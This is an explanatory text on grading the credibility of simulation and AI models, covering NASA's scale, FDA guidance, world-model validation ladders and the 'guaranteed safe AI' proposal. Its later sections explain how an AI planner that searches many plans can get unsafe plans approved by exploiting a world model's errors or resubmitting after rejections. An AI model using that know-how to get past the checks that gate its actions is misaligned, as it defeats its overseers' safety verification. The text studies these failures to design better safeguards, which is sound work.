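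Linda Knudsen of the firm Syncroness made a similar argument for V&V 40, according to NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation. She said the framework should make engineers think about and discuss the evidence they need, ideally before they run the simulation. On this view, a team gets most of the benefit from writing a scale, even an imperfect one, and arguing about it with a reviewer.

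Schroeder, Hund and Kittinger write in *The Need for Credibility Guidance for Analyses Quantifying Margin and Uncertainty* that without such a framework, decision-makers may trust results more than they should, or judge them by who presents them. Psychologists have found that a speaker's apparent expertise, trustworthiness and even accent affect how people judge a message. With a fixed list of factors, every analyst has to answer the same questions.

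The Columbia briefing supports this argument, since a standard summary with an entry for validation would at least have shown the mission's managers Crater's tested range. However, Schroeder and colleagues say only that frameworks may help, and the psychological research concerns persuasion in general and does not test credibility frameworks. A chart full of high grades might reassure managers just as a confident speaker does.

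NASA also supports its worksheet for modellers by citing evidence that hospitals that introduced surgical checklists had fewer deaths and complications. That evidence is persuasive because the researchers counted what happened to patients. An equivalent study of simulation would count wrong predictions or bad decisions with and without the assessment.

While preparing the first edition of its handbook, NASA evaluated models from four current projects, including the water landing of the Orion capsule and the powered descent of a Mars lander. The lessons included using consistent terms, defining accuracy requirements and looking beyond verification and validation. They show that an assessment can improve how a team works, but not that its grades separate accurate models from inaccurate ones.

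The defence works best when the decision-maker reads the reasons behind the grades. NASA's rules make this more likely for poor grades than for good ones, because a missed threshold triggers an explicit warning and a good grade does not. The reasons for a good grade may therefore never be discussed. Managers can correct for this by asking about a 3, as they would about a 1, how wrong the prediction could still be and whether an error of that size would change the decision.

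## Grading models learned from data

Most of the models assessed so far are based on physical laws. Engineers write equations for heat, stress or flow, and measurements supply a limited set of numbers, such as a metal's stiffness. A *neural network* calculates its output through a long chain of simple steps, each with a strength set by a number called a *weight*. Engineers *train* the network by running it on recorded examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs come close to the recorded answers, so they don't have to write an equation for the system itself.

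Suppose the lander team trains a network with 5 million weights to predict the battery's temperature from twelve inputs, such as the ground temperature and the lander's tilt. The training data are temperature records from chamber tests and earlier landers. The team can grade the network on NASA's scale, but some of the levels lose their meaning.

Validation carries over best, because the team can put the real lander in the chamber and compare temperatures as before. The word causes confusion, though, because in machine learning "validation data" often means the data engineers use to choose between versions of a network. NASA would call that calibration, since the choice favours whichever version happens to fit those data. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI models for drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, the FDA calls such data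 *tuning data* and does not use "validation" in this sense.

The domain of validation is harder to define for models learned from data. Even a grayscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Falling within a region that encloses all the test photographs is weak evidence that a new photograph resembles them in the ways that matter.

Technical review and process management need few changes, but the team has to track the training data and the random starting weights as well as the code, because changing any of them produces a different network.

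### Verification without an equation

Verification normally checks whether software solves the intended equations, but most neural networks have no such equations to solve. Engineers can still check that the code reads every temperature in the right unit, and that the network gives the same answers on the computer where they will use it as on the one where they trained it.

They can also test the training software on a problem with a known answer. For example, they can calculate the deflection of 10,000 imaginary beams with the beam formula PL³/3EI, train a new network on the results, and check that its predicted deflection increases eightfold when the length doubles. This can expose bugs in the software, but it doesn't test the battery network.

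The check on numerical error has no close counterpart for a neural network, which has no mesh to refine. The nearest substitute is to repeat the training from different random starting weights. If ten networks trained this way predict battery temperatures between −14 and −8 °C for the same night, the spread shows how much the prediction depends on the starting weights. It does not reveal an error in the training data, which all ten would share.

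NASA defines verification more broadly, as checking a model against its requirements and specifications, so the team can test more. For example, the team can require that colder ground never makes the battery warmer, then search thousands of inputs for a violation.

Verification regains its usual meaning when the network is a *surrogate*, a fast copy of a slower simulation, because the team can measure the copy's error against the simulation's answers. NASA warns in its 2026 handbook that a surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of the original simulation, plus its own.

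### Closed training data

Bad data can make a few numbers in a physics model wrong, but they can affect any prediction a neural network makes. NASA calls data curation "perhaps the most significant component" of the evidence for an AI model. But the team using a network often did not train it. NASA notes that even developers of "open" models often release only the weights, so an outsider can inspect and modify the network but cannot see the training data.

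NASA's level 1 for data pedigree requires the team to know the source of all significant data. Suppose a team takes a published network with undisclosed training data and trains it further on well-documented data of its own. Under a literal reading of the scale, this network scores 0, because the undisclosed data are almost certainly significant.

Closed training data also undermine validation. If the team tests the network on public recordings, nobody outside the company can tell whether the developer trained it on the same ones. The team can avoid this problem by testing on measurements it takes after the network's release.

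### The sensitivity of five million weights

For the top grade on results robustness, analysts must know how sensitive the results are to more than half of the parameters. If each weight counts as a parameter, a model with 5 million weights would require over 2.5 million sensitivities.

*Backpropagation*, the procedure engineers use to adjust weights in training, calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the output, for all the weights at once. A team could measure the effect of every weight this way in seconds, at least for one set of inputs, but would still have to study the effects of changing several weights together.

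The result would be almost useless, because analysts study sensitivity to find out which uncertain quantity to measure better. If the heat path to the lander's radio matters, engineers can test it, but no experiment can measure the true value of an individual network weight. Two networks with quite different weights can also give nearly the same predictions.

It makes more sense to count the twelve inputs and the main training choices, such as the size of the network and which records the team included. Retraining without any records from one earlier lander would show how much the predictions depend on them. To estimate uncertainty, the analysts can vary the inputs as before and add the spread between repeated trainings, but the weights have no measured error ranges to carry through.

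### What NASA wants to see

NASA applies its standard to an AI model when the model predicts how a real system will respond. The standard is less relevant to chatbots, image generators and transcription software, although NASA makes an exception for notes whose accuracy is critical, such as those from a validation test. The handbook lists four kinds of evidence about the training data:

- enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence that the application needs
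- data from both normal and abnormal conditions
- a search for coincidental patterns
- a check that the data are not "too clean"

The first item is hard to satisfy literally because large networks often have more weights than training examples, and many settings of the weights fit equally well. Some of these networks still predict new cases accurately. A practical alternative is to train on half the data, then on all of it, and compare the errors on independent measurements. If the error falls from 5 to 3 °C, more data would probably help further, but if it falls only from 3.1 to 3.0 °C, more data of the same kind probably would not.

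The other three items apply well to the lander. Records from missions that went well contain no failed heaters, so the network has no examples of one. If every test of a weak battery took place in one old chamber, the network may be responding to some peculiarity of that chamber. A network trained on smoothed temperatures may fail on the noisy readings of a real sensor.

NASA also wants evidence that the network's size suits the problem, because a network that is too simple cannot reproduce the system's behaviour and one that is too complex may learn coincidences in the data. The handbook has no new levels for AI models, so a team has to decide what level 3 for verification means for a network.

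### What the drug and device regulators say

The FDA's 2023 device guidance excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models and covers only the physics-based parts of hybrid models. In a stent simulation where a neural network replaces the equations for the alloy's behavior, the guidance would apply to the balance of forces but not to the network's stress calculation, which may be the least certain part of the simulation.

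The draft for drugs does cover such networks. The FDA explains in a footnote that ASME developed V&V 40 specifically for physics-based models, so the agency borrowed only its high-level ideas: the question of interest, the context of use and model risk. The first three of the draft's seven steps apply these ideas, as in the device guidance. In the last four steps, the company plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

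The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model to pick low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the choice, and the consequence of a wrong choice is high because a participant could have the reaction at home, so the model risk is high.

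The FDA says that acceptance criteria should be stricter for such a model but gives no figures. Suppose the company tests the model on earlier participants, and none of the 300 whom it rates low-risk had the reaction. The true rate in that group could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the company then sent 500 such people home, about five could have the reaction there.

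In the other case, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug from camera images. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so consequence is high. The manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch independently, so the FDA rates influence as low and the risk as medium. These ratings seem lenient for isolated faults. If 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 95% of the time, leaving the AI system as the only check.

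Step 4 replaces V&V 40's thirteen factors with a list of things to describe. The company explains the network's structure, where the training and tuning data came from, who labelled them and how, and which data went into any pre-trained network it used. The company also shows that the test data are independent, for example because they come from a different clinical trial. It reports performance with confidence intervals, and if a person will act on the output, it evaluates the person and the model together. Step 4 sets no graded levels or goals, so the plan depends more on early discussion with the FDA, which the agency strongly encourages.

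The draft also addresses *data drift*, the FDA's term for a change in a model's inputs. Drift is rarely a problem for physics models, since the equations for a metal strut stay the same, but a network that checks vials may get worse when the factory installs a new lamp. The FDA wants manufacturers to monitor performance over the product's life and to repeat parts of the assessment after significant changes. If the model's credibility is insufficient, one remedy is to add training data. But a team that uses its test results to decide which data to add has used the test data for tuning and needs new test data.

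*FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*, in Drug Discovery News, listed the draft as still pending in mid-2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by November. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departure of the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The need for guidance is growing, since the FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. For devices, MedTech Dive reported that final guidance on AI-enabled software is on a lower-priority list that depends on resources.

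ICH M15 also covers machine learning. The FDA's version names *overfitting* as the issue to consider for such models. An overfitted model reproduces quirks of its training data and does worse on new cases. M15's definition of verification suits networks because it covers data-processing code as well as equations. M15 also encourages validation with independent data, which it says can be essential for some uses. But it is deliberately general and has no graded levels for machine learning. ASME has a separate subcommittee for machine learning, VVUQ 70.

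### A ladder for world models

None of these texts is specifically about world models. For driving, a world model is typically a network that generates video of what a car's camera would see after a given steering command. Developers use such models to test driving software, called the *policy*. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to them. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

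*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposed conditions that a world model should meet before anyone accepts its verdicts as evidence. The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, adapted two ideas from the accreditation of conventional simulators and from safety standards for automated driving. A simulator has to be accurate enough for a declared use, and its developers have to state the conditions in which it works.

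The main difficulty has been called the *action-coverage gap*. Developers train most driving models on recordings of human drivers, so the models learn to predict the next image only for the combinations of situation and action in those recordings. People rarely steer towards a wall, but faulty driving software might, and so might a planner that searches for high-scoring plans. The models still generate a video of what follows, but their training data may contain nothing to make that video accurate.

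Oefinger and colleagues contrast this with conventional simulators, which they describe as trusted by construction. Crater, the impact model from the Columbia flight, is a counterexample. But its limits were easy to write down as ranges of size and speed. A video model's limits are harder to state because they depend on its training data.

Their ladder has five rungs, and a model must satisfy each one before it can reach the next.

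| Rung | What the developers must show | Tested on the two driving models? |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stable | Yes |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Yes |
| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions match the real world within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and the system detects and rejects inputs outside them | Only the length of time, and only against the command |
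| L3: failure-attributable | Developers can tell whether the world model or the policy caused a failure | No |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Results in simulation correlate with results in reality, within the declared conditions | No |

Verdicts from a model at L0 or L1 do not count as evidence. From L2 up, they are valid within the declared conditions, but they count as evidence that a policy is safe only at L4.

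Unlike the NASA and ASME schemes, the ladder gives a model a single position; NASA, for example, keeps the grades separate. A world model whose simulated results agree very closely with real ones would stay at L1 if it had no method for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. The ladder also has no rating of the stakes, so the required evidence is the same whether the verdict is used to choose the next prototype to test or to decide whether a car may go on the road.

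### The experiment with two driving models

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower rungs to Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), using 400 short clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as turning or stopping. For each clip, they gave the model a command, and a separate network, the ACT-Estimator, estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

| Rung | Measure | Vista | Epona |
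|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Distance from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L0 | The same, with more weight on motion errors (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| L0 | Distance from real driving paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| L1 | Manoeuvre matches the command (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| L1 | Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| L1 | Car ends within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
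| L2 | Longest time with an average error of up to 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was closer to real footage on both visual measures, but Epona followed the commands better on every measure. A team choosing a model for testing by its visual quality would have picked the wrong one. The experiment compared only two models, so it can't show how often this happens. It also can't show why it happened here, because the models differ in design, training data and size.

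Both models passed L1 because the rule requires only that the manoeuvre match the command significantly more often than chance. With 400 clips, a model that got about 16% right would pass. Epona made the wrong manoeuvre in nearly half of the clips, and both models did badly when the car had to start or stop. This is a serious gap for a safety test, since many of the situations it should cover depend on braking.

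The time limit at L2 also allows larger errors than its 1.8-metre threshold suggests. Oefinger and colleagues chose 1.8 metres because it is half the width of a US lane, so that the car would stay in its lane. But the threshold applies to the average error over the whole path up to the time limit, and the error grows with time. If it grows steadily from zero, the error at the limit is twice the average, or about 3.4 metres for both models, nearly a full lane. Some of that error may be along the road instead of sideways. The figure is also an average over 400 clips, so the error in many of them is larger.

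The ACT-Estimator, which took the measurements, makes errors even on real footage. Its paths were off by 0.77 metres on average, and it classified about 94% of manoeuvres correctly. Nobody has shown that it is equally accurate on generated video, where distortions might cause errors. Such errors probably don't explain the main result, because Vista had the more realistic video and still scored worse. Another weakness is that the researchers scored existing Vista videos but generated Epona's themselves, after converting the commands into its format.

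Above all, these tests compare the generated video with the command, not with a real car. A real car on a wet road does not follow its steering exactly, so a model that obeys every command could be wrong. In NASA's terms, the action tests are closer to verification because they check a requirement, and they would earn a grade of at most 1 for validation.

### The rungs that nobody has climbed

Under the ladder's rules, both models reach only L1, and their verdicts do not yet count as evidence. Oefinger and colleagues say more computing power would not change this, because the missing parts require new methods or real-world data.

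To complete L2, developers would have to compare the model's reactions with measured physical behaviour and find a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. The researchers suggest *conformal prediction* as one tool. Suppose a team knows the model's error on 99 recorded drives, and the 90th smallest error is 2 metres. On a new drive of the same kind, the error will then be at most 2 metres with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee fails for a different kind of drive, which is the case developers must detect for L2. They can adapt the method to flag unusual inputs, or train several world models and reject a verdict when the models disagree, though this second approach misses errors that all the models share.

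L3 needs records of real failures, such as times when a human driver had to take over. Suppose a parked van disappears from the generated video and the car drives through the space where it stood. The policy did nothing wrong, but the run counts as a success even though it would have been a crash on a real road. A team needs real cases to learn which failures are of this kind, and Oefinger and colleagues say such data are scarce.

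Related work concentrates on the same middle rungs. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) examines world models for robot arms, including how well the generated motion matches the robot's commands and how failures arise when the robot interacts with objects. Each model generates three versions from the same image and actions, using different random seeds, and its score is the average over the three. A team judging a particular plan would also want to see how much the versions differ, because an average can hide one in which the robot drops the object.

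For L4, Oefinger and colleagues point to WorldGym, a 2025 robot-manipulation project in which policies' rankings in simulation correlated with their real results. A correlation is enough to choose between policies but not to approve one. Suppose three policies crash in 1%, 2% and 3% of real drives, and in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, but a developer who accepts any policy with a simulated crash rate below 0.5% would approve all three. To approve a policy, the developer would also have to measure how far the simulated rates are from the real ones.

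## Rating a world model that judges an AI-generated plan

The most developed proposal for using a world model to approve plans is *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under this proposal, a powerful AI system does not act on the world directly. It submits its output to a system with three parts:

- The *world model* predicts what the output would do in the world.
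- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of the effects that people will accept.
- The *verifier* works out whether the output meets the specification inside the world model. It produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

Suppose a planner writes a pump schedule for a town's water supply, and the specification requires at least 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L) at every tap. The verifier might prove that the chance of a breach in the model is below one in a million. If the model has the wrong diameter for an old pipe, that proof is still correct, but some households may get water with too little chlorine.

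In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model should include all potential future effects that matter to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible.

### How to build and test such a model

They rank the possible world models by how much safety each would give if its developers succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are hidden in the AI system's training data. |
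| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A trained system that generates models of cause and effect. Developers test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written. |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
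| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The driving models Vista and Epona would be at level 1. To reach higher levels, developers could have language models write programs that describe causes, effects and probabilities in a form experts can read. They could also train a network to estimate the probability of each of many theories given the data, so that the verifier does not depend on a single theory. Level 4 would need an immense amount of computation.

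Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with observations while the AI system runs. If the two disagree, a simpler backup system takes over.

Most of the tests in the table concern where a model came from and whether people understand it. A full audit by experts is close to what NASA calls conceptual validation, which rates as level 1. NASA's higher validation levels require measurements, which the monitor supplies only once the plan is under way.

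### The objections and the state of the work

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a proof tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

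Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular software-testing library, made a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather people spend the time listing what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected this objection. They wrote that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can plan reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an accurate model inside an AI system is of little use to people who cannot read it.

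Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model does not have to be exact if it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that its range of predictions always includes what really happens. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature.

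In a dispute with Ammann, Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann answered that with this approach, it is enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. That takes a much smaller calculation, although requiring it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. But this test covers only infection, and Dickson had also mentioned harm from DNA inserted with gene-editing tools.

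The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether any useful plan can pass when judged with a cautious model. A model that predicts an electricity price between zero and infinity is sound, but no plan that depends on the price will pass. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible" and the proposal "vaporware". Another commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

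Ammann accepts part of this. She thinks the approach suits fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, better than fields where the outcome depends on what individual people do.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main programme in this area. In November 2025 it cancelled plans to train specialised AI systems for the work because general models were improving faster than expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Ammann has since taken over the programme from Dalrymple, who is now its technical adviser, according to ARIA's programme page.

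The programme's new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that £18 million has moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also says that early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. Software is a sensible place to start because a computer program is a mathematical object, so a model of it can be nearly complete.

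Ammann lists water operations and grid modelling as possible later applications. For fields such as climate science and macroeconomics, she suggests that the aim may have to change from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent. On NASA's scale, a consistency check would count towards verification but not validation. She also notes that as proofs become easier to check, trust depends more on the specification and the assumptions behind it. For a plan that acts on the physical world, the main assumption is that the world model is correct.

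### Two invented plans on NASA's scale

The following two cases and their grades are invented to show how NASA's eleven factors would apply to a world model that judges plans.

In the first case, an AI planner writes a 24-hour schedule for the pumps, valves and chlorine doses in a town's water supply. A hydraulic model calculates the flow and the chlorine level in each pipe. The town's engineers have used this model for six years to check schedules written by operators, and they have compared its results with readings from sensors at 40 points in the network.

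In the second case, a planner proposes a ten-year reform of a national electricity market that would introduce regional prices and new payments for reserve power stations. A broad model of the economy and society predicts prices, blackouts, investment and household bills. An AI system wrote most of the model, using thousands of publications and public statistics.

A wrong decision could kill people in either case, so both have the highest consequence grade in NASA's risk matrix. The water company has some data from the real network, which lowers the model's influence to 2 and makes the cell yellow. The reform has no comparable evidence, so its cell is red.

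| Factor | Water schedule | Market reform, at best | Reason for the reform's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| Data pedigree | 3 | 1 | The team knows the main sources but cannot trace how each one shaped the model |
| Verification | 3 | 3 | The team can test the code thoroughly and prove some of its properties |
| Validation | 3 | 1 | Nobody has run this market |
| Technical review | 3 | 0 | No panel of equals has reviewed the model |
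| Process management | 3 | 3 | Software records every version and change |
| **Results** | | | |
| Use assessment | 2 | 1 | First use |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 1 | Some important inputs, such as future political support, have no formal source |
| Uncertainty characterisation | 3 | 1 | Nobody can put reliable numbers on how companies and voters will respond |
| Results robustness | 3 | 3 | The team can run the model thousands of times with different parameters |
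| Technical review | 2 | 0 | The same problem as for the model |
| Process management | 3 | 3 | Software records every run |

The reform gets a 3 on the four factors that more computing and careful records can improve, so a report that began with them would look reassuring.

The model fails on validation first because there is no referent to compare its results with. The team could test it on earlier market reforms in other countries, which might count as representative systems and earn it a 2. But the AI system that wrote the model had already read about those reforms, so good agreement could be the result of calibration. The next country to reform its market would provide a fairer test, if the team recorded its prediction beforehand.

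This is also the first use of the reform's model, which limits its use assessment to 1. The water schedule gets only a 2 on this factor, although the engineers have used its model for years, because the model has only judged schedules that people wrote. An AI planner may switch pumps far more often or in an unusual order.

*Unlisted side effects* can lower even the grades of 1 for validation and use assessment, since both require the model to include what matters. Suppose regional prices make electricity so expensive in one area that a small water company there pumps less in the evening, and pressure in its pipes drops. The reform still passes, because neither the market model nor the specification includes water pipes. Both grades fall to 0 once somebody notices the omission. The verifier cannot detect it, because it checks the plan only against effects that the model includes.

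Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling unpredictable people by defining a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe under every one. In the electricity market, if the set includes every bid that a power company could make, hardly any reform will count as safe. If the team leaves out bids that look irrational, it may leave out the one that a company later uses to drive up prices. A few large companies set much of the price, so their individual choices do not average out as those of millions of households do.

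The reform gets 0 for both reviews because a peer review in NASA's sense requires equals, and the reviewers are not equals of the AI system that wrote the model. If the AI system has combined more economics, engineering and law than any panel can follow, the panel can check parts of the model but cannot vouch for all of it. Another AI system might be an equal, but it may share the same mistakes if it learned from the same publications. The water schedule is easier to review because it covers four pumps for one day and an experienced operator can read it.

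A reasonable programme would require a score of at least 2 on each of these factors. The reform model falls short on seven of the eleven. The water model meets every threshold, but its 3 for validation is based on schedules that nobody chose for their high scores in the model.

### Why a search finds the model's errors

In ordinary validation, engineers choose test conditions for reasons unrelated to the model's errors. The lander's engineers, for example, picked chamber tests that resembled conditions on the Moon. A planner, by contrast, tries many plans in the model and submits the one with the highest score. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, and choosing the highest score favours both kinds.

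Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

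The effect grows with the number of plans. If all plans are equally good and the standard deviation of the errors is *s*, the best score is too high by an average of about 1.5*s* for 10 plans, 2.5*s* for 100 and 3.2*s* for 1,000.

In the water example, suppose every schedule the planner tries would leave 0.18 mg/L of chlorine at the worst tap, below the minimum of 0.20. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L, so the water company approves only schedules with a predicted level of at least 0.30. An unsafe schedule passes only if the model overestimates its chlorine level by at least 0.12 mg/L, or 2.4 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.8%. The chance that at least one of *N* schedules passes is 1 − 0.992^*N*.

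| Schedules tried | Average overrating of the best | Its average predicted level | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 mg/L | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.5*s* | 0.26 mg/L | 8% |
| 100 | 2.5*s* | 0.31 mg/L | 56% |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | 0.34 mg/L | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 schedules, the planner almost certainly finds an unsafe one that the company will approve. This happens without the planner trying to deceive anyone, and even though the model is exactly as accurate as the engineers believed.

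Real plans differ in quality, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of the paper's figures confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Suppose the quality of the plans is also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation *s* as the errors. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6*s* above the average plan. About half of this reflects real quality, so the plan is about 2.3*s* better than average and overrated by the same amount.

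Smith and Winkler proposed using Bayesian statistics to correct each score for this effect before choosing a plan. In this example, the correction halves each plan's lead over the average. The correction requires the team to know how large the errors are and how much the plans really differ.

If the model's errors were normally distributed, a wider margin would also work. If the water company demanded a predicted level of 0.50 mg/L, hardly any unsafe schedule would pass even after a million tries. But a model's errors are usually larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose 1% of schedules switch two pumps in a rare order, and the model's errors on these are ten times larger. If the engineers validate the model on 50 randomly chosen schedules, there is a 61% chance that none is of the rare kind, in which case the model will look accurate. Among 1,000 schedules, about ten are of the rare kind, and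 the model overrates the best-scoring one by about 0.77 mg/L on average, so the planner will nearly always choose a rare schedule.

### Experiments with learned world models

Engineers have known for years that a search can exploit errors in a learned model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) cites an older case from Boney and colleagues in which more searching made a plan's true result worse while its predicted result stayed good. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens with current world models, which predict a summary of what a camera would see after a robot or simulated agent acts.

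The *cross-entropy method*, a common search method, starts with 300 random action sequences. It keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, generates 300 similar ones, and repeats this 30 times. After each round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator that served as the real world. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall. The plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while their predicted results kept improving.

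The planner solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so exploitation is common but not inevitable.

*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes one matched case of the same kind. A planner that refined its plan four times pushed a block to its goal, while one that refined its plan twelve times got a better score but failed.

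*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of failure. In a *search failure*, the model would have given a good plan the best score, but the planner never tried it. In a *scoring failure*, the model gave a bad plan a better score than a plan known to work. On two tasks, pushing a block and getting past a wall, most failures were search failures, so more searching could help. On two sets of robot-arm tasks, most were scoring failures, and a search four times as large improved the predicted results but not the real ones.

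The researchers also tested where the scoring went wrong. The score measures how close an outcome is to a picture of the goal. On one set of robot-arm tasks, scoring the outcome that the simulator produced separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Scoring the world model's prediction of that outcome gave an AUC of 0.54. The definition of success was therefore sound, and the errors came from the world model's predictions.

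These are small tasks in simulators, and the models take camera images as input, so the percentages do not carry over to a hydraulic model. The reason for the failures should still apply, because any planner that chooses by predicted score will favour plans that the model overrates.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to validate the model on plans that the planner has selected. Tian and colleagues suggest running the planner on about 50 problems and carrying out its plan after every round. The water company could test the planner's top-ranked schedules in one isolated district and compare the measured chlorine levels with the predictions. If 50 selected schedules are all safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

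The company also has to repeat the test when it changes the planner or the model. Jia and colleagues found that just storing the block-pushing models' numbers with less precision turned most failures from search failures into scoring failures. Lengthening the search also requires a new test, because a longer search selects different plans.

*A second model* helps if its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose the planner searches 1,000 schedules with the first model and submits only the best one to the second. The second model played no part in the choice, so if its errors are independent, it passes an unsafe schedule only 0.8% of the time, the same rate as without a search. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rate rises to about 19%. Two models that use the same wrong pipe map could easily have errors this correlated.

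If the planner can submit another schedule after each rejection, it is also searching against the second model. After 100 attempts, the chance that an unsafe schedule has passed is 56% again. The company should therefore limit the attempts, count them, and report the number with the result.

*Penalties for uncertainty* lower a plan's score when the model may be wrong about it. Developers often train several models and lower the score when the models' predictions disagree. Using one model to judge whether its own prediction is unusual works badly. Tian and colleagues tested several such measures on failed and successful plans, and the best had an AUC of 0.63. The search had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked normal.

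A check that uses different information worked better. A small separate network looks at the predicted situations and estimates which actions would lead from one to the next. If these differ from the planned actions, the plan loses points. In the wall task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. About a quarter of the plans still failed. A planner that searches for plans that also pass this check might find its weaknesses.

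The failed plans in this task exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images. Tian and colleagues got 82% after training the model further on corrected labels, slightly better than with the penalty. In NASA's terms, the fault was in the data pedigree.

Ammann's sound over-approximation is the strictest version of this remedy. If engineers can prove that the real chlorine level is never more than 0.15 mg/L below the prediction, for any schedule, then every schedule with a predicted level of 0.35 mg/L is safe. This holds however long the planner searches, because the limit also covers the schedule that the model overrates most. Engineers cannot establish such a limit by sampling, because the sample may miss rare bad cases. They have to derive it from knowledge of the system, such as the fastest rate at which chlorine can decay in these pipes. Nobody has comparable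 knowledge of how power companies will respond to a reform.

*A narrower context of use* gives the planner fewer errors to find. The water company could allow only small changes to schedules that operators have already run. The limits have to cover combinations of settings, as with speed and air density in the parachute tests, and not only each setting separately. When Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range of the training data, the share of solved problems that the planner lost fell from 52% to 37% in the wall task. It stayed at 16% in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because the planner combined ordinary actions into unusual sequences.

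Reducing the model's influence can work even better. On the robot-arm tasks with the AUC of 0.54, Jia and colleagues ignored the model and carried out the average of 30 recorded demonstrations from similar situations. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

For the electricity reform, a narrower use could be predicting whether regional prices would overload a particular power line, because engineers can test a model of the transmission grid against measurements. The effects on bills, investment and politics would still be left to other evidence and human judgement.

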